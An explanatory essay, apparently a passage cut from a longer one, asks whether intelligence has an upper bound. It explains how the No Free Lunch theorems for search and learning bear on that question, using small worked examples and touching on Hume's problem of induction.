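# Whether intelligence has an upper bound, and what the No Free Lunch theorems imply for it

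## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Intelligence has an upper bound if there is a level that no possible mind, whether human, animal or machine, could exceed. People have discussed this idea mostly in connection with artificial intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one more intelligent than itself, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Such a process either passes every level eventually or has a level it never exceeds, which Ord (2026) calls a "ceiling" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

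The question is whether there could be a most intelligent possible mind and, if so, whether it would be far above us or close to us. Ord lists possible limits, some much higher than others. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to find things out, could lose a game to an opponent with a big enough advantage, and could not predict some chaotic systems. Progress might also stop well below that level, because of the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or a lack of training data. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if we count collectives of AI systems. They add that a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, would still not be all-knowing or all-powerful.

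The disagreement about distance is partly about how much of the scale humans take up. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, has argued that they take up very little, with the village idiot and Einstein close together. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues for a wider band. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to climb from 1300 to 2800. Most evidence of this kind comes from board games, which may be unusual, and it covers only the human range and what lies below it. AI Impacts leaves open how far the scale extends above us.

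All of this assumes that intelligence is a single quantity. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more hesitant when the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether it had an upper bound. In *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, a transcript of the exchange, he compares this to asking for an upper bound on strength, where the answer depends on what one means. He thinks there is some smartest system for a fixed amount of computation, but that systems can be arbitrarily smart if computation isn't limited.

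### What people mean by intelligence

There is no definition of intelligence that everyone accepts, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes before comparing humans with machines. In conversation, the word covers at least three things, and each can easily occur without the others.

The most familiar measure of intelligence is a score on a test, such as an IQ or a chess rating. A score depends on a particular set of questions or opponents, and it mostly compares people with one another. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better.

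People also call someone intelligent for coping well with whatever comes up. A neighbour who can fix a tap and sort out a muddled tax return has an ability that a chess rating doesn't measure. Intelligence in this sense is performance over a range of problems. In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and the psychologist David Wechsler had offered a similar definition in 1958. Definitions differ in how wide the range must be. *General intelligence* is competence or learning ability across a broad range of tasks. *Universal intelligence* is competence across all computable environments, that is, every situation a computer program could in principle simulate, including a great many that no human has ever faced.

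Intelligence can also mean speed at learning new tasks. Suppose two people join an office card game, one who has played for thirty years and wins on the first night, and one who has never seen the game but is winning by the end of the week. Many people would call the newcomer more intelligent. So would François Chollet, an AI researcher who in 2019 defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", taking into account what the learner already knew and how much practice it had. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of artificial general intelligence by whether they describe systems that can already do things or systems that can learn to do them, and they prefer the second kind. The distinction also applies to today's language models. Genewein and colleagues point out that anyone comparing a language model with an ideal learner should look at the procedure that trains the model. A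 finished model can be fairly compared only with an ideal learner that has seen the same training data.

### Problems, methods and biases

The No Free Lunch theorems are mathematical results from the 1990s. Some writers think they settle whether intelligence has an upper bound. The theorems are about problems and methods, and both words have a narrower meaning there than in everyday use.

A problem is a function that somebody has to learn or search. The function is a rule that gives a label or a value to each of a set of cases. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) use the example of a bowl of oatmeal, which is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, so there are eight possible bowls. The problem is the rule that labels each bowl tasty or not, and there are 256 such rules. The eater tries a few bowls and has to guess whether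 the rest are tasty. In a search problem, the cases are options and the rule gives each one a value, such as the price at each petrol station in a town. A driver looking for the lowest price learns each station's price only by driving past.

A method, or algorithm, is a fixed rule that turns past observations into the next guess or the next place to look. Expecting today's breakfast to be like yesterday's is a method. Sterkenburg and Grünwald count the methods for predicting breakfast over three mornings using only how the earlier bowls tasted. Each method must contain a guess for the first morning, one for the second morning after a good bowl and one after a bad bowl, and one for the third morning after each of the four possible pairs. That makes seven guesses with two choices each, so there are 128 methods. One always predicts a tasty bowl, and another predicts a good bowl after two bad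 ones. For the purposes of the theorems, a learning mind is also a method, though an enormously complicated one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald leave some doubt about whether this is true of people, since everyday human reasoning may involve informal elements that no such rule captures.

How well a method works depends on which problems its user meets. A distribution over problems gives the chance of meeting each one. A courier who works in one town will never meet most of the address lists that are mathematically possible, because the addresses lie along the same streets and the same customers keep ordering. The textbook version of the courier's task is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of places. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, presumes that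 their methods now suit the lists that interest them. A method's expected result is the sum of its results on all the problems, each multiplied by the chance of meeting that problem. A *uniform* distribution gives every problem the same chance. Statisticians call a distribution a prior when it expresses what somebody believes before seeing any data.

Inductive bias is the set of assumptions by which a learner prefers some generalisations from its data to others. Expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow requires one, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, observe, because past sunrises do not logically imply the next. They also have an example with numbers in which the bias is easier to see. Suppose a rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, and suppose it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11.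 What does it do to 0? Most people will guess 0, on the theory that the rule leaves every number alone. But the rule

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

fits just as well, since the product on the right is zero at all three observed points, and it turns 0 into 9. (The arithmetic wraps round after 18, as the hours on a clock do after 12.) About 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations. Preferring the plain one seems sensible, but the preference comes from the person guessing and is nowhere in the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe it as a central insight of machine learning that any method working from data alone must have some bias of this kind, which determines where it does well and where it does badly.

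### Hume and the origin of the theorems

The No Free Lunch idea is that all methods of search or learning perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. David Wolpert published the first theorems, for learning, and in 1997 he and William Macready added a version for search. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Wolpert credits the name to the computer scientist David Haussler. Wolpert loosely describes the learning theorems as a formal version of worries about induction (inferring what one has not observed from what one has) that go back at least to the philosopher David Hume. The Santa Fe Institute, where Wolpert works, also presents the theorems as a mathematically precise form of Hume's observation.

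Hume gave the argument in 1739 and again, more briefly, in 1748. The later version, *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, uses the example of bread. The bread Hume ate before nourished him, and he expects the next loaf to do so too. The only link he can find between the two is the supposition that the future will resemble the past. Pure reason cannot prove this, because there is no contradiction in the Sun failing to rise tomorrow, or in something that falls from the clouds like snow and tastes of salt. Experience cannot prove it either, because it shows at most that the future has resembled the past up to now, and anyone who extends that to tomorrow has assumed the point in question.

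Hume attributed expectations such as that bread will nourish us to custom, a kind of natural instinct that works well enough, and he never proposed that people give them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that scholars still dispute how much he meant to conclude. Most readers have taken him to deny that induction has any justification, but some scholars think he was making a psychological claim, that people do not in fact arrive at these expectations by reasoning.

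One of Wolpert's illustrations resembles the bread example. Professors Smith and Jones each design search methods, and Smith's have beaten Jones's on most problems so far. If every logically possible world counts equally, betting on the past winner does worse than betting on the past loser as often as it does better. The record alone therefore gives no reason to bet on Smith next time, even though doing so seems natural. One also needs an assumption about which worlds are likely.

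Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model of natural selection to test whether long experience, or evolution, could supply the missing assumption. Each creature is born with one fixed rule for the numbers 0 to 18 and dies the first time its rule gives a wrong answer. After three days, all the survivors have rules that fit the data. But if the original population contained every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on a new number on day four. Selection helps only if the original population was already skewed toward useful rules. Ebtekar and colleagues think real populations were, because molecules can form simple computing devices, so rules that simple circuits can compute would have been more common. That is an assumption about our world, and Hume would have asked what justifies it.

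Sterkenburg and Grünwald match the theorems only with Hume's argument about pure reason, and note that a sceptical conclusion also needs his argument that justifying induction by experience is circular. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, thinks researchers are wrong to trace the theorems to Hume, and that they instead formalise the "new riddle of induction" of the twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman pointed out that any past record fits many patterns, and that these disagree about what comes next. The example with 4, 8 and 11 is a small case of the riddle. Lauc seems right about the form of the theorems, because they cover every possible way of continuing the data, including ways that nobody would call a continuation, but Hume's demand for a reason to prefer one of them still applies.

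### The main answers

Writers disagree widely about what these ideas imply for a ceiling on intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, hold that the theorems make truly general intelligence infeasible. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have publicly objected to their further claim that humans are not general either. A more modest answer is that the theorems rule out only perfection at everything. Sterkenburg and Grünwald's preferred version states only that any method that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another method does well. Others consider the theorems irrelevant to the world we live in. AISafety.info, which publishes introductions to the risks of AI, argues that a machine needs to do well only in our universe, which is far from random, and *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) gives a similar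 answer for scientific research. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorems' practical relevance depends on which learning problems the real world contains, while *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects that the theorems would make general intelligence futile, contrary to experience. Another answer is that nobody could test a claim about a ceiling. AI Impacts concedes that we have no general measure of intelligence that is meaningful across the space of possible minds, and without one it is hard to say what observation would show that a ceiling had been reached.

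## What a claim of an upper bound would have to say

Tic-tac-toe skill has a ceiling because a careful player can always force a draw, and no extra intelligence will beat an opponent who does so. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a world that contains only such games, whose inhabitants would soon learn to play perfectly and could then improve no further. Chess also has an optimal strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but the search is too large for any practical computer. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect Go player. The best conceivable chess player is therefore very different from the best one anybody could build, and a claim that chess skill has a ceiling could refer to either.

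The claim that intelligence has a ceiling becomes definite only once somebody specifies a measure of intelligence, a class of agents to compare, and a limit on the resources those agents may use.

### Measure, agents and budget

A claim of an upper bound has to say how it measures intelligence, because a limit on one kind of performance need not limit another. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023) equates intelligence with generalising well from few examples, and derives an upper bound on that. This bound need not limit how much an agent could eventually learn from many examples.

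The class of agents must be defined with the same care, especially when the claim is that machines cannot surpass humans, because the claim depends on which humans are meant. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as exceeding what tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts could do on a single problem in ten years, using only the technology of 2010. Without that limit on technology, the experts could build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer, so no machine would ever count as better than humans.

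People disagree about whether resources belong in the definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that they don't, because we do not normally judge how intelligent something is by how much it consumes, and it would be odd to deny that machines were intelligent because they ran on a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) takes the opposite view and defines intelligence only for agents with finite memory, finite computing power and a finite channel to the world. Under either definition, a claim about an upper bound has to specify the resources available, just as working out a car's top speed requires knowing its engine even though the definition of speed doesn't mention engines.

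Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* gives a toy example in which the upper bound on an agent's performance depends on its time limit. The agent has three procedures for choosing an action. They take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the actions they choose score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average. If the agent must act within six seconds, no program built from these procedures can average more than 0.5. If it has seven seconds, the upper bound rises to 0.7.

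Russell and Subramanian also have a notation that keeps all the parts in view. They write V(l, M, **E**) for the average result of program l on machine M in a set of environments **E**, with each environment weighted by its probability. A complete claim of a ceiling then has this form:

for every program l that M can run, V(l, M, **E**) ≤ b.

V is the measure, the programs are the agents, M is the budget and b is the ceiling. Changing the measure, the agents or the budget can change the ceiling.

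### Upper bound, maximum and supremum

An *upper bound* is a value that no member of a stated class of agents exceeds on a stated measure. Any larger value is also an upper bound, so ten metres and a kilometre are both upper bounds on human height. The most informative upper bound is the lowest, called the *supremum*. If an agent in the class reaches the supremum, the supremum is also the *maximum*, and that agent is the best in the class or ties for best.

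The scores in a class of agents can have a supremum, or least upper bound, but no maximum. If the class has one agent for each positive whole number n, and agent n scores 1 − 1/n, the scores run 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. They get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it. Intelligence in this class has an upper bound, but no agent is the most intelligent, because the next one always scores higher.

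The same thing happens with at least one serious measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages performance over all computable environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that computer programs can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible score but that none can attain it. Intelligence could therefore have an upper bound without there being a most intelligent mind.

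### Why a finite ceiling can mean very little

Suppose some ability has a score s that starts at 0 and has no limit. Now replace every score with s/(1 + s). A score of 1 becomes 0.5, a score of 9 becomes 0.9, a score of 999 becomes 0.999, and no finite score becomes 1. The ranking does not change, because whenever t is larger than s,

t/(1 + t) − s/(1 + s) = (t − s) / ((1 + s)(1 + t)),

which is positive. Whoever was ahead is still ahead, but a scale that had no ceiling now has one at 1. The trick also works in reverse. Hutter turns a score I that stays below 1 into 1/(1 − I), which grows without limit as I gets close to 1.

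Chess players already use both kinds of scale in practice. Ord explains that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength, with some constants added. Strengths are defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. A player of strength s has odds of s to 1 of beating an opponent of strength 1, which is a probability of s/(1 + s) if we ignore draws. A tenfold rise in strength adds 400 Elo points.

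| Strength | Elo points above the opponent | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 400 | 90.9% |
| 100 | 800 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same players, but the first multiplies, the second rises in equal steps, and the third flattens out below 100%. Over forty years, chess programs gained 1,500 points, which means they became about 5,600 times stronger, or went from winning half their games against a 1300-rated opponent to winning about 99.98% of them. Someone who looked only at the win rate might conclude that chess programs had hit a ceiling decades ago.

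Tests of AI systems behave similarly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives each AI model a capability number with no fixed maximum, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert that number into a predicted test score between 0 and 100%. The same capability number can correspond to a predicted score near the top of the range on an easy test and near the bottom on a hard one.

A scale is *ordinal* if only the order of its scores means anything. On an ordinal scale, "intelligence has a finite ceiling" and "intelligence has no ceiling" can describe the same agents. If for every agent there is a better one, the scores can rise forever or approach a limit, depending on how we assign the numbers. Rescaling cannot create or remove a best agent, though, so it is still meaningful to ask whether a maximum exists. Even if one does, its score can mislead. In Ord's example, a system's average time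 between failures becomes infinite when the system becomes perfectly reliable, but its success rate has only reached 100%.

Insisting on the natural scale may not settle whether there is an upper bound. Hutter thinks the original bounded scale is more plausible for his chess example, because going from t to t + 0.001 seems like a tiny gain wherever it happens. But he concedes that among agents close to the top, a tiny advantage might decide who survives, as a split second decides a race. Ord doubts that there is always a fact about which scale is more natural.

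Some evidence suggests that the spacing of scores is much less reliable than their order. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the capability of AI models from ten benchmarks. Six seemed to work differently for models released in different years, which can happen when newer models were trained on the questions. Leaving those six out hardly changed the ranking of 496 models (rank correlation 0.998), but it did change the distances between them, and a claim about how far a ceiling is above us depends on those distances.

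The safest way to state an upper bound on intelligence is to name something that even the most intelligent agents cannot do. For example, it is true on any scale of intelligence that no agent can win at tic-tac-toe against a careful opponent.

### Several tasks and no best agent

So far each agent has had one score. But intelligence in the broad sense covers many tasks, so there may be no single ranking of agents to rescale. One agent *dominates* another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. An agent is *undominated* if no other agent in the class dominates it.

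Three hypothetical agents are each scored out of ten on proving theorems and on settling quarrels. Ada scores (9, 2), Ben scores (5, 5) and Cleo scores (2, 9). In any pair, each agent outscores the other on one task, so all three are undominated and none is best.

If we average the two scores, the winner depends on how we weight and scale them. With equal weights, Ada and Cleo tie on 5.5 and Ben comes last with 5. Ada comes first if theorems get any extra weight, and Cleo does if quarrels get it. Ben never comes first on a weighted average of these scores. But if we first apply s/(1 + s) to each score, which leaves the order on each task unchanged, the equal-weight averages are about 0.78 for Ada and Cleo and 0.83 for Ben, so Ben wins. He also wins if we judge agents by their worst task. Dominance doesn't depend on any of these choices, but often no agent dominates all the others.

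This standard fails completely when the range of tasks is wide enough. Leike and Hutter prove that if every computable environment counts as a task, every agent is undominated. If one agent is said to dominate another, the two must act differently in some situation. We can then construct an environment that leads to that situation and, from then on, gives full reward to an agent that acts as the supposedly worse one does and nothing to an agent that acts otherwise. The supposedly worse agent does better there, so the other does not dominate it. Even an agent that never does anything is undominated. The proof relies on environments built to favour one particular agent, and few people would object if a measure left them out, but leaving them out or giving them little weight is a choice made in designing the measure.

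Some definitions of superintelligence require something stronger than dominance. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) follows I. J. Good and calls a machine superintelligent only if it far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. If tic-tac-toe counts as a domain, no such machine can exist, because a careful human already plays it perfectly. This would be a poor reason to expect an upper bound near the human level, since a machine could tie with us at tic-tac-toe and be far better at everything else.

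### Some program must score highest

On a fixed machine with a fixed measure, some program must achieve a maximum score. A memory of n bits can hold at most 2ⁿ different programs, each with some average score, and a finite list of numbers has a largest member.

Russell and Subramanian apply this to chess on a computer with 8 megabytes of program memory. That is 2²⁶ bits, or about 67 million, so there are about 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess. One or more of those must have the best expected results under tournament conditions, though Russell and Subramanian don't identify which.

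People who expect very rapid progress accept the argument too. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether AI systems could improve their own software faster and faster without new hardware. A footnote states that a fixed stock of hardware can run only finitely many algorithms, which sets a fundamental limit on how intelligent a system running on it could be.

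This argument works only if the budget is fixed. A program that can rent more servers, or store its notes on another computer, is no longer confined to the original n bits. If machines of every size are allowed, there are infinitely many programs, and there need not be a highest score among them. A bigger machine that is at least as fast can run the smaller one's best program, so the best score never falls as machines grow. It might level off, approach a supremum without reaching it, or grow without limit. Paul Christiano's answer also separated fixed from unlimited computation.

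The argument doesn't show how high the bound is. It applies equally to a pocket calculator and a computer the size of a planet. Similarly, there are finitely many poems of up to a hundred English words, so at least one must come top under any scoring method, but this doesn't tell us whether it is much better than anything in print. Forethought says there is tremendous uncertainty about how far its limit lies above the first AI systems able to automate AI research, and that other limits might apply well below that limit. Hutter sees no good argument that humans are close to the top of the scale. He doubts that we are already near-optimal at achieving our goals, but says he can't rule it out.

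Anyone who wants to use a ceiling to predict what future minds will be like therefore needs a further argument about where it lies.

### The forms a ceiling claim can take

The claims that people make, or could make, differ a great deal in what they would require:

- *A ceiling at chance.* No agent does better on average than blind guessing. This is true of predicting tosses of a fair coin, where a genius and a parrot have the same expected score. Applied to intelligence in general, it would mean that nobody is really more intelligent than anybody else, and it is the form closest to the No Free Lunch theorems.

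- *A ceiling near the human level.* Some agents are much better than others, but the best possible machine is about as good as a person, or perhaps as a large group of people. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* describes a position like this, on which no machine could exceed the general intelligence of humans, Einstein included. It needs a reason why the limit should fall close to us in particular. The paper itself points out that a system could face an upper limit on its powers and still have room to improve from Einstein's level.

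- *A ceiling far above the human level.* There is a best possible agent for the budget, and it could do many things that no human or group of humans can. This is compatible with everything in the finite-programs argument, and with superintelligence.

- *A ceiling that agents approach but never reach.* For every agent in the class there is a better one, though the scores never pass some limit. On an ordinal scale this is the same claim as "there is no upper bound". It becomes a separate claim only if the distances between scores mean something, for example if the remaining improvements make almost no difference to what an agent can do.

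- *No single top at all.* Several agents, or very many, are undominated, and which of them counts as the most intelligent depends on how we weigh the tasks. All of them might be far better than any human at every task we care about, so this form puts no limit on how far above us a machine could be.

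## The No Free Lunch theorems and why they are true

Averaged over all possible problems, every method performs only as well as blind guessing. The proofs use little more than counting.

### Searching for a good option

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a searcher who faces N options, each with one of K possible values, so there are Kᴺ possible problems. The searcher looks at one option at a time, learns its value, and uses everything seen so far to choose a new one. After m looks the searcher has a sequence of m values, and we judge the search method by that sequence alone, for instance by the best value in it.

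Now take any particular sequence of values and any two methods, a and b. According to the search theorem,

Σ P(sequence | f, m, a) = Σ P(sequence | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over all the problems f. In words, if we add up the probability of seeing that sequence over every problem, all methods have the same total.

To see why, take a method that involves no randomness, and count the problems on which it produces the values y₁, y₂, …, yₘ in that order. It always looks at the same option first, because it has no data yet, and exactly one in K problems gives that option the value y₁. The method then moves to another option. Whichever it picks, the remaining problems include every possible way of assigning values to the unseen options, so again exactly one in K gives the new option the value y₂. Each look divides the number of remaining problems by K, so after m looks Kᴺ⁻ᵐ are left, whatever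 the method. Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem in the same way, by induction on m, with more bookkeeping. A method that uses randomness is a mixture of methods that don't, so it has the same total.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* explains the idea with a die. If all functions are equally likely, choosing one is equivalent to rolling a fair die once for each option to set its value. Knowing some of the rolls doesn't help predict the others.

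A small example illustrates the theorem. Suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, and each is either empty (0) or holds a coin (1), which gives eight possible problems. A searcher wants to find a coin and may open two boxes. One method always opens A and then B. An adaptive method opens A first, then B if A held a coin or C if A was empty.

| Contents of A, B, C | "A, then B" sees | The adaptive method sees |
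|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each pair of values appears exactly twice in each column, as the formula predicts (2³⁻² = 2). Both methods find a coin on six of the eight problems, though they fail on different ones. There are twelve methods for opening two boxes, since the searcher has three choices of first box, two choices of what to open after a coin, and two choices after an empty box. All twelve succeed on exactly six problems, because whichever box is opened first holds a coin in four of the eight, and whichever is opened second holds a coin in two of the four where the first is empty.

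Every method has the same average, so we can calculate it from the simplest one. If a fraction p of the possible values count as good, m looks find at least one good value on a fraction 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ of all problems. For the boxes this is 1 − (1/2)², or three quarters. If one value in ten is good, twenty looks succeed on about 88% of problems. Wolpert and Macready suggest using such averages as a benchmark. If a method improves no faster than the benchmark on a real problem, its designer can hardly claim it suits the problem.

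The theorems imply that, averaged over all problems, a searcher who keeps moving uphill is no better at finding a high point than one who keeps moving downhill, which is hard to believe at first. Likewise, a method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the rest, and its total losses must equal its total gains. Wolpert often writes that one method wins on "as many" problems as another, but he means that each win or loss counts in proportion to its size.

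Two methods can have equal averages without being interchangeable. One of Wolpert and Macready's examples can be set in a town with three petrol stations, A, B and C, each of which may be cheap, middling or dear. Ann and Raj each check two stations for the lowest price. Ann starts at A, then goes to C if A was dear and to B otherwise. Raj starts at B, then goes to A if B was cheap and to C otherwise. If A is cheap, B middling and C dear, Ann sees a cheap price and a middling one, while Raj sees a middling price and a dear one. No arrangement of prices reverses this, so that Ann sees the middling and dear prices and Raj the cheap and middling ones. Yet over all 27 arrangements, Ann finds the lower price in five, Raj does in five, and they tie in 17. Wolpert and Macready think one method might beat another by a lot on a few problems and never lose by a lot, because many small losses offset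 those wins.

### Learning from examples

Strauss and Balasubramanian observe in *No Free Lunch* that the theorems for search and for learning come from the same basic insight. Unlike a searcher, a learner usually cannot choose which cases it sees. Its *off-training-set error* is the share of unseen cases it gets wrong. According to the learning theorem, if labels are yes-or-no, every learner's off-training-set error is exactly one half when averaged over all labelling rules with equal weight.

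Schaffer (1994) described this as a conservation law in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, because success in some learning situations must be balanced by an equal amount of failure in others. Wolpert (1996) developed the theory at length in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. He had already proved in *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error* that pure reasoning cannot show that a learner that fits the examples well will also do well on other cases.

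A forager knows of four kinds of mushroom, each either safe or poisonous, so there are sixteen possible rules for which kinds are safe. A reliable friend has told the forager that kinds 1 and 2 are safe, which leaves four possible rules. The table shows the share of the two unknown kinds that each of three guesses gets wrong under each rule.

| Truth about kinds 3 and 4 | Guess: both safe | Guess: both poisonous | Guess: 3 safe, 4 poisonous |
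|---|---|---|---|
| safe, safe | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| safe, poisonous | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| poisonous, safe | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| poisonous, poisonous | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| *Average* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The remaining guess, 3 poisonous and 4 safe, also averages one half. If the friend's information had been different, four other rules would fit and the average would still be one half, so the average over all sixteen rules is one half too. The general proof is that, for any case the learner hasn't seen, half of the rules that fit the data label it yes and half label it no, so any guess about it is wrong under half of them.

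Sterkenburg and Grünwald find the same pattern in their example of three breakfasts, which has eight possible histories. Each of the 128 methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last.

A learner can change how much its error varies from rule to rule, but not its average error over all rules. Suppose it gives a probability for each label, and its error is the probability it gave to the wrong one. A learner that always answers 50% has an error of one half under every rule, while the error of one that is always certain can range from 0 to 1. The theorem also holds when the labels are partly random, because every situation in which a learner's chance of error on an unseen case is 20% has a mirror image in which it is 80%, and a uniform distribution gives both the same weight.

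### Choosing the method that did worst

Researchers often choose between learning methods by *cross-validation*. They hide part of the data, train each candidate method on the rest, and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the hidden part. Wolpert imagines a scientist who instead keeps the one that makes the most mistakes, which he calls *anti-cross-validation*. Averaged over all problems, the two procedures do equally well on cases outside the data.

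This follows from the learning theorem. Once the list of candidates is settled, each scientist's whole procedure is a fixed rule that turns data into guesses, so each scientist is a learner. In the mushroom example, suppose the only candidates are "call everything safe" and "call everything poisonous". Both known mushrooms are safe, so cross-validation picks the candidate that calls everything safe, and anti-cross-validation picks the one that calls everything poisonous. The first two columns of guesses in the table show their results. Each does better than the other under one rule, and they tie under the other two.

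Wolpert doesn't recommend choosing methods this way, and he finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would. He also concedes that it is difficult to construct actual problems on which anti-cross-validation wins. But he argues that our preference for cross-validation must rest on some belief about which problems we are likely to meet, and that nobody has stated that belief precisely. He speculates that lopsided match-ups like the one between Ann and Raj might one day give us a reason to prefer cross-validation without relying on such a belief.

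Wolpert and Macready have a similar result for search that fixes the problem and averages over methods. Suppose two methods have each spent some time on the same problem, and we must continue with one of them. Averaged over all pairs of methods, continuing with the one that is ahead does no better than continuing with the one that is behind. So even with a reasonable assumption about the problem, we can't justify choosing the method that is ahead unless we also assume something about the methods.

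### The theorem in the textbooks

Many people know a different theorem by the same name. It appears in the 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, and is about a learner's worst case, whereas Wolpert's theorem is about the average. *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) objects that researchers often cite Wolpert for the claim that no model can be best at everything, when he proved roughly that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. The textbook theorem is closer to the claim those researchers want to support.

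Suppose a learner gets m labelled examples, where m is at most half the number of possible cases. For any such learner, there is a labelling rule and a distribution over the cases for which it has at least a 1/7 chance of ending up with an error of 1/8 or more. The error is the probability of mislabelling a fresh case from that distribution, whether or not the case was among the examples. A different learner, which ignores the data and always answers with the correct rule, makes no errors on the same problem.

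Harvey (2018), in *Machine Learning Theory*, gives a short proof. All cases are equally likely, and a fair coin toss for each case determines the labelling rule. The examples cover at most half the cases, so a randomly drawn case is new to the learner at least half the time. On a new case the learner is wrong half the time, as with the mushrooms. Its average error over all the rules is therefore at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average can't be higher than every value in it, so for at least one rule the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more.

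The constants come from one more step. Let q be the chance that the learner's error on this rule is 1/8 or more. An error is never greater than 1, so the expected error is at most

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/8.

This has to be at least 1/4, which is possible only if q is at least 1/7.

*No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a proof that a computer can check. It replaces the coin tosses by sorting the rules into pairs that differ only on one case the learner hasn't seen. Both rules in a pair produce the same examples, so the learner makes the same guess about that case under both and is wrong under exactly one.

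The proof treats all rules as equally likely, but the theorem does not assume this, so pointing out that our world is not random does not refute it. But the theorem is also a much weaker claim about how learners compare. It would still be true if one learner beat another on nearly every problem, as long as the better learner did badly on at least one.

Sutherland (2023), in *Lower Bounds / No Free Lunch*, stresses that the distribution on which a learner fails depends on both the learner and the number of examples. The theorem therefore doesn't describe a single problem on which every learner fails, and a learner that fails on some problem with a hundred examples may do well on it with ten thousand.

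Sutherland also proves a version for learners that consider only a limited set of rules. What matters is the set's *VC dimension* d, which is the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For any such learner with m examples, some problem that one of the rules solves perfectly still leaves it with at least a 1% chance of an error above

(d − 1) / 32m.

If d is 101, this is about 0.3% for a thousand examples and 0.0003% for a million. So the unavoidable error becomes tiny as the data grow, if the correct rule is in the set.

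Ben-David (2024) uses rats to illustrate the need for some such restriction. A rat pays attention to the taste and smell of its food, but not to the noises it hears while eating. If it also took note of noise, light, temperature and the time of day, every meal would be unusual in some respect, and a rat that fell ill wouldn't know what to blame. Ben-David concludes that no learner can be sure of succeeding on every learnable task, and that there can be no best learner. "Best" here has to mean at least as good as every other learner on every problem. This doesn't limit how well a learner can do on the problems that suit it.

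### What the theorems assume

The search theorem applies when the options and values are finite in number. Wolpert and Macready point out that any search on a digital computer meets this condition, since the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, typically 32 or 64.

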